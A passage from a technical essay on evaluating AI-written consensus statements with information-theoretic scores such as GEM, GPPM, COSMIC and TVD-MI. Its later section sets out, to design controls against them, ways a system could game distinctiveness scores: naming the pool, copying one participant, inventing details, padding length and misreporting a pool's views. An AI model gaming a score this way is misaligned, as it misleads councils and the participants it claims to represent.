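For an ordinary similarity score between 0 and 1, the drop after a swap gives a lower bound on the information instead. If the pairing is random, the information is at least 2 × drop² nats, or about 2.9 × drop² bits, by Pinsker's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher include among their tools. *TreeReview*'s largest BERTScore drop was 2.6 points out of 100, which gives a lower bound of only about 0.002 bits. That is too low to show whether the reviews were generic.

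Poole and colleagues show how to bound the information from above and below when the exact probabilities are available. Their method divides each statement's probability under its own deliberation by its average probability across a random batch of deliberations, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is a lower bound if the batch average includes the statement's own deliberation, and an upper bound if it doesn't.

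Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.08 under its own deliberation and 0.001 under each of nine others. It contributes 3.17 bits to the lower bound and 6.32 bits to the upper bound. If its probability under each of the others were 0.07, the contributions would be 0.17 and 0.19 bits. The bounds are therefore closest together for the generic statements that the test is meant to catch. Real statements have far smaller probabilities, but the contributions depend only on the ratios between them.

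### Bits about a pool and bits about one person

A statement can reveal a lot about a pool but hardly anything about any individual. If each of 100 commuters independently supports or opposes an exemption with equal probability, a statement giving the exact number of supporters reveals, on average, about 4.4 bits about the pool but only 0.007 bits about a given commuter. A statement that copied one commuter's opinion could reveal as much about the pool, but all of that information would come from one person.

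The figure of 0.007 bits applies to a reader who knows nobody's opinion. A reader who already knew the views of the other 99 could subtract them from the total and learn the last person's view exactly, which is 1 bit of information. *Differential privacy* protects against this reader. It requires a procedure to include enough randomness that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

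Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, express this guarantee as a cap on information. If the procedure that writes the statement satisfies it, then

*I*(*O*ᵢ; *S* | everyone else's opinions) ≤ min{ε, ε²} nats,

where *O*ᵢ is participant *i*'s opinion. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits, whatever the distribution of opinions.

The cap on what the statement reveals about the whole pool is much looser. For *n* participants it is min{*n*ε, (*n*ε)²} nats. With ε = 0.1, a statement from a group of five can reveal at most 0.25 nats (about 0.36 bits), so strong privacy would make the group's statements nearly pool-generic. A statement from a group of 1,000 can reveal up to 100 nats (about 144 bits). Protecting individuals' privacy therefore does little to justify a generic statement from a large group, although a high cap doesn't guarantee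 a distinctive one.

The cap also does not keep an individual's view secret when people agree. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry is the same. With enough entries, a noisy average reveals each person's value almost perfectly, about 1 bit each. The cap still holds, because a reader who knew the other entries would already know the remaining one. Consensus statements report this kind of agreement. If nearly all the commuters want the number 14 bus, their neighbours can infer from a statement reporting this what any one of them probably wants. The cap also applies to a reader who knows none of the opinions only if those opinions are independent of one another.

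A stricter standard, *free-lunch privacy*, requires the output to be almost equally likely whatever the whole group's data are. In Cuff and Yu's form, the output carries less than ε nats of information about the whole group, however many members it has. For a consultation on a known issue, a small ε would make every statement pool-generic.

### What the bits leave out

The number of bits a statement reveals limits how useful it can be. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, consider a reader who must answer a question about a source text using only a summary of it. They prove that the mutual information between the summary and the source puts both a lower and an upper limit on the reader's error rate, whatever the question. If a statement reveals little about the pool, a reader cannot recover the rest from it.

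The upper limit on the error rate is weak. It is 1 − κ*e*^*I*, where *I* is in nats and κ is a constant that doesn't depend on the summaries. For four equally likely sources κ can be 1/4, so 1 bit guarantees an error rate of no more than 50%. When the sources vary as much as real opinions do, κ can be so small that the limit is close to 100%. Darrin and colleagues also don't consider fluency and coherence, and they look at how useful a summary could be in the best case.

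A statement can carry information in its wording rather than its meaning. A system could write "Policy should be fair and regularly reviewed" for the commuters and "Policy should be regularly reviewed and fair" for the residents. An ideal reader who knew this pattern would get a full bit about the pool from the word order, but a council would learn nothing from it.

A statement can also be informative but false. If a system reliably reversed what each pool wanted, "Do not fund the number 14 bus" would identify the commuters just as well as C does. Checking a statement's accuracy requires comparing its claims with what the participants wrote.

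The bit count doesn't measure importance either. Suppose one pool in 64 mentions a broken ticket machine and a different one in 64 contains a threat to boycott the scheme. A statement that identifies either pool reveals 6 bits, though the boycott surely matters more to the council.

Like retrieval scores, bits do not measure whether the participants accept the statement. C would still reveal 2 bits if the commuters had unanimously rejected it.

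## Estimating the bits with language models

Calculating mutual information requires the probability of a text, which nobody knows exactly but a language model can estimate. The model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear gives the estimate for the whole text. In practice, people add the logarithms of these probabilities, because the product is usually too small for a computer to store.

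Xu and colleagues use these probabilities in GEM, short for "Generative Estimator for Mutual Information". They wanted to score a review of a scientific paper without having a perfect review to compare it with. GEM takes a candidate review *x* and a second review *y* of the same paper, called the reference, and calculates

GEM(*x*, *y*) = log *q*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y*),

where *q* is the language model's probability. For the first term, the prompt contains the candidate. For the second, it contains the words "Not Available" instead. The difference is the PMI of the two texts, with the model's probabilities in place of the true ones, and its average over many papers estimates the mutual information.

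In a deliberation, the candidate would be the consensus statement and the references would be the participants' opinions. GEM would then measure how much better the model predicts the opinions when given the statement.

Suppose one commuter wrote only "Exempt hospital staff." The table gives invented probabilities for each token when the prompt is empty, when it contains statement B (spare people with no alternative to driving), and when it contains statement C (the plan with the number 14 bus and an exemption for night-shift hospital staff).

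| Token | Nothing | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| hospital | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| staff | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| full stop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whole opinion | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻⁸ |

B makes the opinion eight times as likely, a gain of 3 bits, mostly because it reveals that the topic is who should be exempt. C gives a gain of 7 bits. A call for fair and regularly reviewed policy would probably give almost none.

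With several participants, the tester can predict each opinion separately and average the gains. Adding them up would be a mistake, because if five commuters all demand a bus, the sum counts that demand five times. To estimate the bits about the whole pool, the tester has to have the model predict all the opinions in one sequence. The first demand for a bus then helps the model predict the second, so the statement gains little from the repetition. A statement can also score higher on a sequence for saying how many people held a view, which hardly helps to predict any one opinion. But the result depends on the order of the opinions, and the text may become very long.

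Consensus statements also break GEM's assumption. Xu and colleagues assume that the two reviewers worked independently once they had the paper, but a consensus statement is written from the same opinions it is used to predict. A statement that copied one commuter's paragraph would make that paragraph much more likely, and that gain alone could raise the average. Looking at each participant's gain separately would reveal this.

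### Removing credit for what everyone knows

Part of C's gain comes from the issue, and a method from work on paying reviewers can remove that part. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying a reviewer more when their review helps to predict another reviewer's review of the same item. Its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) uses the score log *q*(*y* | *x*). A reviewer could earn something under this rule by paraphrasing the abstract, since the other reviewer probably mentions the same subject. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) therefore also gives the model a synopsis *θ*, such as the abstract, and uses log *q*(*y* | *x*, *θ*). Repeating the abstract then adds little, because the model already has it.

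Both mechanisms use a single term. That is enough for payments, because *q*(*y*) doesn't depend on what the paid reviewer wrote. It is not enough for comparing deliberations, since a long opinion has a tiny probability whatever the statement says. GEM-S, the version of GEM with a synopsis, supplies the synopsis to both terms:

GEM-S(*x*, *y*) = log *q*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) − log *q*(*y* | *θ*).

For a consensus statement, the synopsis could be the issue plus a blind statement. If B is the blind statement in the example, the second term uses 2⁻¹² instead of 2⁻¹⁵. If C predicts the opinion just as well when B is also given, C now gains 4 bits, all about the pool, and a statement that repeats B gains none.

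A perfect predictor would need only the issue, because a blind statement adds no information about the pool. A real model may not predict exemptions until some text mentions them, and the estimate would then count that idea as information from C. Giving the model the blind statement as well corrects for this weakness.

The choice of synopsis can greatly change the score. Xu and colleagues had language models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and used human reviews as the references. GPT-4o's reviews scored 20.1 without a synopsis and 7.6 with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the score fell to 2.8.

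Several language models beat the human reviewers on the first two scores, but the humans scored highest on the last. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeat limitations that authors already admit to, whereas human reviewers leave them out. A consensus statement could similarly look informative by repeating the council's briefing paper, so the synopsis should include the briefing too.

### Experiments with GPPM and GSPPM

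Lu and colleagues tested both mechanisms on reviews from ICLR 2020, before machine-written reviews were common. They drew 500 pairs of human reviews, each pair on the same paper, and replaced one review in each pair with a review written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They used Llama 2 to compute the probabilities. The table shows how far the score fell, the standard error for their 500 pairs, and what the standard error would be for 50 pairs.

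| Mechanism | Replacement | Mean drop | Standard deviation | Standard error, 500 pairs | Standard error, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| GPPM | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| GSPPM | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GSPPM | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

With 500 pairs, both mechanisms rank the human reviews first, GPT-4's second and GPT-3.5's third. With 50 pairs, GPPM would usually fail to detect the difference between humans and GPT-4, because the drop in score is no larger than its standard error. GSPPM would usually detect it, because conditioning on the abstract removes noise as well as undeserved credit.

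Neither mechanism is much use for judging a single review. The score differences roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that GPT-4's review beat the human one in about 44% of pairs under GPPM and 36% under GSPPM. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that negative differences are common and point out that payments only have to be right on average.

They also ran GPPM on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. In both collections, the average score fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced the whole review with a review of something else.

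### Experiments with GEM

Xu and colleagues first compared GEM with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and −0.06 for BERTScore. The highest correlation, 0.54, came from asking GPT-4o to judge the reviews against a list of criteria.

They then altered human reviews of the 300 ICLR papers in six ways. The first three remove information, so a good measure should give a lower score. The last three keep the content but change the wording or length, so the score should not rise. The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations.

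| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

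The third row matters most for consensus statements, because a review written from the abstract is close to a blind statement. GPT-4o rated it above the review by someone who had read the paper. The GEM score dropped slightly, and the GEM-S score dropped three times as much. Several models given the whole paper outscored the human reviewers on GEM-S, so the drop was not simply a penalty for machine-written text.

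Xu and colleagues also ran a test much like a swap test on Yelp, replacing a restaurant's review with a review of a different restaurant. GEM fell by 0.52 standard deviations. GEM-S, with the type of restaurant as its synopsis, fell by only 0.28, so much of GEM's drop may have come from differences in restaurant type. BERTScore fell by 0.72, more than either, which suggests that a simple similarity score can be adequate when the wrong text is about something else.

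### Rewriting the texts first

Before GEM scores the reviews, GPT-4o turns each one into a list of short lines that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer criticizes". Otherwise, predicting a reviewer's style could raise the score. In the test with the instructor's grades, skipping this step lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.30.

The quality of the rewriting matters. When Xu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o, the correlation fell to 0.27. Rephrasing a review with Llama now raised its GEM score by 0.12 standard deviations, and meaningless sentences raised it by 0.14. Their results for GEM without rewriting don't help explain this, because the table repeats the same three figures for the first three changes and the last three, probably by a copying error.

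The published instructions would not work for testing consensus statements, because they require GPT-4o to leave out specific details of the paper, including its topics, ideas and methods. Applied to C, they might produce "The statement supports an exemption and suggests a use for the revenue", which gives no more information about the commuters than B does. A version for deliberations should standardise the style but keep every position, reason, condition and name.

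### Why the scores are not literally bits

The scores of 20.1, 7.6 and 2.8 for GPT-4o's reviews came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When Xu and colleagues scored the same reviews with the 8-billion-parameter version, they got 48.0, 18.7 and 12.8, so at least one set of figures must be far from the true amount of information. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 20.1 and 48.0 correspond to 29 and 69 bits. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved is about 24 bits for 300 independent pairs, so no distribution-free method could certify either figure.

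The reason becomes clear when one separates the estimate into three parts:

average GEM = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + δ₀ − δ₁.

Here δ₀ is the average extra surprisal caused by the model's imperfect predictions when it has only the standard prompt, and δ₁ is the same quantity when it also has the candidate. Neither can be negative. A weak model may be poor at predicting what reviews usually contain, which makes δ₀ large. Adding any review to the prompt improves these predictions, so δ₁ is smaller and the candidate's score rises. This probably explains why the smaller model gives higher scores.

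The estimate can also be too low. Reviews by an early version of Gemini scored −0.26 with the fullest synopsis, although true mutual information is never negative.

GEM is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Xu and colleagues prove that a more informative reviewer will score at least as well as a less informative one, apart from a small error, but the proof assumes the model's predictions are nearly correct. In practice, the ranking of the reviewing systems is more reliable than their scores. The two sizes of Llama ranked them very similarly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93.

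The difference δ₀ − δ₁ could make a platitude look informative, because even A might show a small model what kind of language people use in a consultation. A fairer baseline would replace GEM's "Not Available" in the prompt with another blind statement, so that both terms include the same kind of text.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities are consistent, meaning that *q*(*x*)*q*(*y* | *x*) equals *q*(*y*)*q*(*x* | *y*). Over 5,328 pairs of reviews, the two products had a rank correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because both products are much smaller for long reviews, and length alone would produce a high correlation.

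### Estimating information from embeddings

COSMIC, which Darrin and colleagues propose for summaries, estimates how much the summaries reduce uncertainty about the source texts, without using token probabilities. It converts every source text and summary into an embedding, fits a *Gaussian mixture* (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions) to the embeddings, and calculates the estimate from that mixture. This gives one score for the whole summarising system, so it cannot identify a single bad summary.

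Darrin and colleagues compared COSMIC with human ratings of summarising systems. The rank correlation was 0.54 for relevance, 0.53 for consistency with the source, 0.47 for fluency and 0.23 for coherence. ROUGE-1, a version of ROUGE that counts single shared words, did slightly better on all four, but unlike COSMIC it needs human summaries for comparison. The comparison was also uneven, because COSMIC was calculated from unrated summaries and the other measures from the rated ones.

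They obtained similar results with scores from models that imitate human raters. COSMIC correlated with scores for whether a summary covers the main ideas and whether its content comes from the source, but not with scores for grammar. It also correlated with conciseness, which surprised them.

Another experiment tested whether four automatic classifiers, including one for sentiment, gave the same answer for a summary as for its source. COSMIC's correlations with this agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.63, while BERTScore's ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 and were higher for every classifier. Darrin and colleagues call COSMIC competitive, which is fair, but these results give no practical reason to prefer it. They also report mixed results in French and Spanish, which they attribute to a lack of good embedding models.

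A more basic problem with COSMIC is that a team with few deliberations has too little data to estimate mutual information reliably. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) warns that general estimators of mutual information become unreliable when the data have many dimensions and samples are scarce. A single bell-shaped distribution over lists of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 parameters unless one restricts its shape, and fifty deliberations cannot determine them. Estimating information about the pool is even harder, because it would require many pools that had discussed the same issue.

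### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probabilities with a question. They show a language model two texts and ask whether both seem to come from the same source. Some pairs really do, and the others are random mismatches. Their score, TVD-MI, is

TVD-MI = (share of true pairs accepted) + (share of mismatched pairs rejected) − 1.

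If the model accepts 90% of the true pairs and rejects 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives 0 on average. The name refers to *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Apart from sampling error, the score can't exceed the distance between the distributions of true and mismatched pairs. The maximum score is 1, so it can't rise further once the model classifies every pair correctly.

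Robertson and Koyejo compared this score with two log-probability methods, GPPM and a two-term difference like GEM's, on ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each collection, GPT-4o-mini followed about 30 instructions. Some were to do the task faithfully or vary only the style, and others were to distort the content or make little effort.

All three methods separated the good texts from the bad in all ten collections. The average gap was about 5.3 standard deviations for TVD-MI, 2.4 for GPPM and 2.0 for the two-term difference. For a judge that also saw the source, the gap was 3.5. Without the source, the judge preferred the bad texts in three of the ten.

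These large gaps are between averages over many pairs. For single pairs, Robertson and Koyejo report the AUC, the chance that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one bad text. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. TVD-MI averaged 0.73, the two-term difference 0.67 and GPPM 0.66. TVD-MI is therefore much better at comparing systems than at judging one text.

All the methods did badly on peer reviews. The AUC was 0.54 for TVD-MI, 0.48 for the two-term difference and 0.42 for GPPM, where guessing would give 0.5. Robertson and Koyejo blame the extreme compression, since a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper. A statement based on five short opinions involves much less compression, but one based on 100 opinions could involve more.

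They then altered the texts in one collection, summaries of posts on the website Reddit, without changing the content. The changes flipped the case of every fifth letter, inserted formatting tags, added a string of X's or scattered short codes through the text. These were the AUCs:

| Method | Unaltered | Letter case | Tags | X's | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.714 |
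| Two-term difference | 0.689 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.552 |
| GPPM | 0.638 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.606 |
| Judge with the source | 0.655 | 0.598 | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.536 |

Robertson and Koyejo conclude that TVD-MI is the most robust, but it had the highest AUC after every change mostly because it started higher. Its average loss was 0.04, the same as the judge's, compared with 0.05 for GPPM and 0.10 for the two-term difference. The altered texts also looked strange, and nobody would submit them as consensus statements. Robertson and Koyejo did not test the more realistic trick of adding as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not.

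TVD-MI also did not beat the judge on every collection. The judge with the source separated good texts from bad by a wider gap on translations of books (3.5 standard deviations to 3.1) and summaries of medical papers (8.1 to 6.5). Robertson and Koyejo repeated the comparison on small samples of these two collections, using Llama 3.3 instead of GPT-4o-mini for both methods, and the judge still led, by 4.7 to 1.9 and 9.7 to 6.7. They did not repeat it on any of the eight collections where TVD-MI had led, so it is unclear whether that lead would hold with another model.

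For consensus statements, the mismatched opinions should come from another pool that discussed the same issue, as in a retrieval test for pool-genericness. The published question includes an instruction to consider similar topics. This would then need to be replaced with an instruction to consider positions and reasons and ignore the shared topic.

### What each estimator needs

| Estimator | Requirements | Result | Main assumption |
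|---|---|---|---|
| GEM and GEM-S | Token probabilities and a model to rewrite the texts | A rough PMI for each pair | The model's errors are about the same with and without the statement |
| GPPM and GSPPM | The same | A log-probability for each pair | The texts under comparison predict the same opinions |
| COSMIC | Embeddings and many samples | One figure per system | The embeddings contain the important differences |
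| TVD-MI | A judge model and mismatched pairs | One figure per system, from yes-or-no answers | The mismatched pairs differ only in what the test should measure |

Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. Lu and colleagues offer a version of GPPM that works without them, although Robertson and Koyejo list GPPM as requiring them. A model splits the reference into separate judgements, rates each from −3 (the candidate strongly contradicts it) to 3 (the candidate strongly supports it), and adds up the ratings. This version usually did worse on the ICLR reviews, and a point on the scale may not always represent the same number of bits. It does detect when the candidate reverses a position in the reference, which many similarity scores miss.

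Length affects GEM and TVD-MI differently. GEM adds up gains over tokens, so long opinions tend to produce larger scores than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens makes deliberations easier to compare, but the result is then in bits per token. A longer statement can also hold more information, and should score higher if it does. Comparing it with a blind statement of the same length shows how much of the gain comes from the participants' opinions. For TVD-MI, extra details give the judge more to match, but they stop raising the score once the judge can identify every pair.

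If the same model wrote the statement and rewrote the opinions, its habitual phrases may appear in both, and this shared style can produce a false gain. An evaluator from the same model family might also assign those phrases high probability. Using different model families for writing, rewriting and scoring reduces the risk.

The evaluator model's training data can push the score either way. If the data didn't cover a local bus network, a statement that mentions the number 14 bus scores higher for supplying a fact that every participant already knew. If the issue is famous, the model may predict the usual arguments without the statement, so the statement adds less. Opinions that were already online when developers trained the model are a particular problem, because the model may have memorized them. Comparisons between pools on the same issue are safer than comparisons between issues.

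### A procedure for 50 deliberations

No published study has used these estimators on consensus statements, so the following procedure is a proposal. It combines GEM-S with TVD-MI and assumes the team can rerun its statement-writing system.

1. Arrange the deliberations as 25 issues with two pools each, and take the same number of opinions from every pool, for example five. If all 50 deliberations are on different issues, the team can still compare the statements with blind ones, but not with another pool's.
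2. Have the system write one statement for each deliberation and two blind statements for each issue, all with the same word limit.
3. Use a language model to rewrite the opinions and statements as lists of short claims in one format. Tell it to keep every position, reason, condition and name, and check 20 of the results against the originals.
4. Choose a model that provides token probabilities and comes from a different family from the system. Try out the prompts on material from outside the 50 deliberations, then leave them unchanged.
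5. For each opinion *o*, prepare three prompts. All three contain the issue, any briefing that the participants received, and the first blind statement. Then add one more text to each: the pool's own statement *x*, the second blind statement *b*, or the other pool's statement *x′*.
6. Calculate log₂ *q*(*o*) under each prompt. The gain over the blind statement is log₂ *q*(*o* | *x*) − log₂ *q*(*o* | *b*), and the gain over the other pool's statement is log₂ *q*(*o* | *x*) − log₂ *q*(*o* | *x′*). The second may be larger, because the wrong pool's statement can mislead the model. Average each gain over the five participants, and check whether one person accounts for most of it.
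7. Average the two pools on each issue, which leaves 25 figures for each gain. Draw 25 issues at random with replacement, calculate the mean, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the means is an approximate confidence interval. Resampling whole issues is necessary because the two pools on an issue are not independent.
8. Show a second model each statement with its own pool's opinions and, in a separate request, with the other pool's. Ask whether the statement came from those opinions. If the model accepts 45 of the 50 true pairs and rejects 40 of the 50 mismatched ones, TVD-MI is 0.7. To convert this into a minimum number of bits, first halve it, because a random draw from two pools would pick the right one half the time. Pinsker's inequality then gives about 2.9 × 0.35² ≈ 0.35 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. Resample the issues for this figure too.
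9. Report both gains and TVD-MI with their intervals, the models, the prompts and the share of participants who endorsed each statement. If the log-probabilities and TVD-MI disagree, read the statements and opinions for the issues where they differ most. If every interval includes zero, the team has found no evidence that the statements reflect their pools, but 25 issues may be too few to detect a small effect.

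## Controls, legitimate generality and gaming

If a statement scores no better than a blind one, its score is no evidence that the model used what the participants said. A higher score, such as a pool-swap drop of 0.45, is harder to interpret because it could be excellent for one pair of pools and mediocre for another. To judge it, the tester needs floor and ceiling scores from the same deliberations.

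### Placing a score between a floor and a ceiling

The floor is the average score of several blind statements written by the same model under the same word limit. It can differ between pools because the model's default guess may fit one better than another. Suppose a blind statement has a fit score of 0.60 with the commuters' opinions and 0.56 with the residents'. Its drop is then 0.04 for the commuters and −0.04 for the residents. These two drops always cancel, so averaging over both pools would give a floor of zero and hide the commuters' advantage.

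To estimate the ceiling, someone can read the commuters' opinions and write a statement by hand. It takes less work to remove each commuter's opinion in turn and score it against the remaining commuters and against the residents. Neither method gives a strict limit. An opinion includes remarks that nobody else shares, so a good statement could score higher than the average opinion. A model could also outscore a human writer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the Habermas Machine outperformed human mediators, although that comparison was not about distinctiveness.

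If *s* is the statement's score, *F* the floor and *H* the ceiling, its placement is

(*s* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

With a floor of 0.04 and a ceiling of 0.54, C's drop of 0.45 gives a placement of 0.82. B, the exemption for people with no alternative to driving, has a drop of 0.03 and a placement of −0.02.

C may have been a lucky draw from the system's output. Suppose the system writes ten statements from the commuters' opinions, and their drops average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A drop of 0.45 is about what one would expect from the best of the ten. The system's placement is then 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.06 from the ten statements alone. The tester should report 0.82 when assessing the statement the council will receive, and 0.52 when comparing this system with another.

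The ratio becomes useless when the floor is close to the ceiling. The results of Chooi and colleagues for conservative voters show this, though their score measures acceptability and lower values are better. A voting rule called veto by consumption, which used the voters' rankings to pick one of the 20 sampled statements, can serve as the ceiling. Its average score was 0.0013 on abortion and 0.0003 on healthcare.

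On abortion, the blind statement scored 0.2775 and the statement written from descriptions of the voters scored 0.1065, which gives a placement of 0.62. On healthcare, the blind statement already scored 0.0050. The statement written after reading 20 others scored 0.0178, which gives a placement of −2.7 even though the two scores are only 0.013 apart. Raw scores are better to report in such a case.

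### When two pools agree

The main objection to testing for distinctiveness is that two pools may want the same thing. A statement that fits both is then correct, and a distinctive one would have to exaggerate or invent a difference. This could realistically happen, since *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that separate groups in a demographically representative British sample shifted their positions in the same direction on some topics.

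The remedy is to measure how much the pools' opinions differ and to expect the statements to be distinctive only in proportion to that difference. The formula for comparing regenerated statements also works for opinions. It subtracts the average similarity between pools from the average similarity within them.

If similarity is the cosine between embeddings, this estimates ½‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average embeddings of the two pools after each embedding is scaled to length 1. Disagreement within a pool therefore doesn't create a gap by itself.

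Suppose the city also asks the commuters and the residents whether to reopen the central library on Sundays. Nearly everyone in both pools says yes, mostly to help schoolchildren. Two systems each write several statements for every deliberation, and the tester calculates the gap between the two pools' statements in the same way. The figures are invented.

| Issue | Gap between opinions | Gap between System 1's statements | Gap between System 2's statements |
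|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Library | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

How much System 1's statements differ between the two pools depends on how much the pools' opinions differ. This is not true of System 2, although the two systems' average distinctiveness scores are almost equal. System 2 writes nearly the same thing for both pools about the charge. On the library, it writes to the council that the commuters want Sunday opening timed to the number 14 bus, which only one of them mentioned. The gap between its two library statements is more than seven times the gap between the pools' opinions, a sign that it has misreported at least one pool.

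A ratio slightly above 1 is not a concern. Statements from one pool usually vary less than the opinions behind them, which can widen the gap between statements. The measure also depends on a similarity score that may mostly reflect the topic, so it helps to have participants simply rate the proposal as a separate check.

The gap between two pools' opinions can also be misleading because a consensus statement covers only what each pool agrees on. The commuters might argue among themselves about trains and the residents about parking, while each pool agrees only that disabled drivers should be exempt. The opinions would differ a lot, but the correct statement would be the same for both pools.

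To allow for this, the tester can list the claims made in either pool and ask both pools to vote on all of them. Suppose 12 claims reach 80% support among the commuters, and 10 of these also reach it among the residents. Then only two claims could make the commuters' statement both accurate and distinctive. This count is a better guide than the gap between opinions, but the voting takes more of the participants' time.

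Pools can also look similar because a language model wrote their opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. The average cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote them from stored notes, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and those users may have differed in other ways. Still, a small gap between two pools of model-written opinions would be poor evidence that the people agree.

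### Ways to score well without expressing the group

A system can get a high distinctiveness score in ways that have little to do with what the pool agrees on.

| Strategy | Example from the commuters' deliberation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Name the issue or the pool | "Commuters from the outer suburbs want a fair congestion charge." | Mask the names |
| Copy one participant | "My neighbour leaves the hospital at 5 a.m. and there is no train." | Paraphrase, and count who supports each claim |
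| Add invented detail | "Build a 400-space car park at the suburban station." | Check every claim against the opinions |
| Write at greater length | C, followed by 15 more remarks taken from the opinions | Fix the length |

**Masking names.** A retriever could easily trace the first statement to the commuters, though it expresses little more than "Policy should be fair." To prevent this, the tester can replace the names with "the policy" and "the participants" in both the statements and the opinions. It is hard to decide what counts as a name. Masking "number 14 bus" and "hospital" would remove much of what makes C informative. A reasonable rule is to mask only the terms that appeared in the council's question, its briefing or its description of the pool before anyone gave an opinion. Even this rule removes some real content, such as the location in a request to hold the next meeting in the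 outer suburbs, so the tester should report the scores with and without masking.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the data processing inequality to limit how much cosmetic changes, such as paraphrasing, can raise a score. If the estimated score is always within ε of the true information, a rewrite made without access to the reference can raise the average score by at most 2ε. This guarantee does not cover consensus statements, because the system that writes them has read the reference opinions and can copy from them.

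Paraphrasing the statement removes the credit for matching someone's exact words, but the statement can still get credit for an idea that only one person holds, so the tester also needs to count how many participants support each claim. A paraphrase may also drop a condition or lose the nuance of a carefully chosen phrase.

Giving too much weight to a minority is a milder version of the same problem. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the Habermas Machine tended to do this after processing the critiques, but not before. If the minority's views set a pool apart, the extra weight would make a statement more distinctive but less representative.

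**Checking claims.** No commuter asked for a station car park, but the idea resembles their opinions more than the residents', so it could increase the pool-swap drop. A person or a model can catch such additions by splitting the statement into claims and looking for opinions that support or contradict each one. A strict check would also reject legitimate compromises. For example, if some commuters wanted the charge to run from 6 to 9 a.m. and others from 8 to 11, C's hours of 7 to 10 would appear in nobody's opinion. The tester can ask the participants about such claims before rejecting them.

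Working claim by claim also improves the distinctiveness score. Xu and colleagues modified TVD-MI, the score based on a model's judgment of whether two texts share a source. Their version splits the references into claims, checks whether the candidate supports each one, and compares the share supported in the matching reference with the share supported in an unrelated one. If a statement supports six of the commuters' 20 claims and one of the residents' 20, the difference in shares is 0.25. The statement "The charge should take account of people's circumstances" might support eight in each pool, for a difference of zero.

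In their experiments, the original TVD-MI failed to score reviews with reversed verdicts significantly lower on two of three peer-review collections. The claim-by-claim version passed every test that used degraded reviews on all three. But the unrelated references came from other tasks, so a test for pool-genericness would again need another pool's opinions on the same issue.

A longer statement can match more opinions, and some scores rise even when the extra text is empty. When Xu and colleagues added the same meaningless sentences to every review, GPT-4o-mini gave higher ratings on all three collections, and the GEM score rose significantly on one. Setting the same word limit for all statements, including the blind ones, prevents any of them from gaining an advantage through length. But some pools contain more agreement than others, and a 40-word limit could cut real conclusions. Writing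 each statement at 40, 80 and 160 words would show whether the extra length adds anything specific to the pool, but it would triple the number of statements to score.

These controls cover only the tricks the tester has thought of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their tests and recommend letting an adversary search for new ways to raise the score. For consensus statements, the tester could give a second model the scoring rule and a mediocre statement, and ask it to raise the score without adding anything the pool agrees on.

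### What model judges reward

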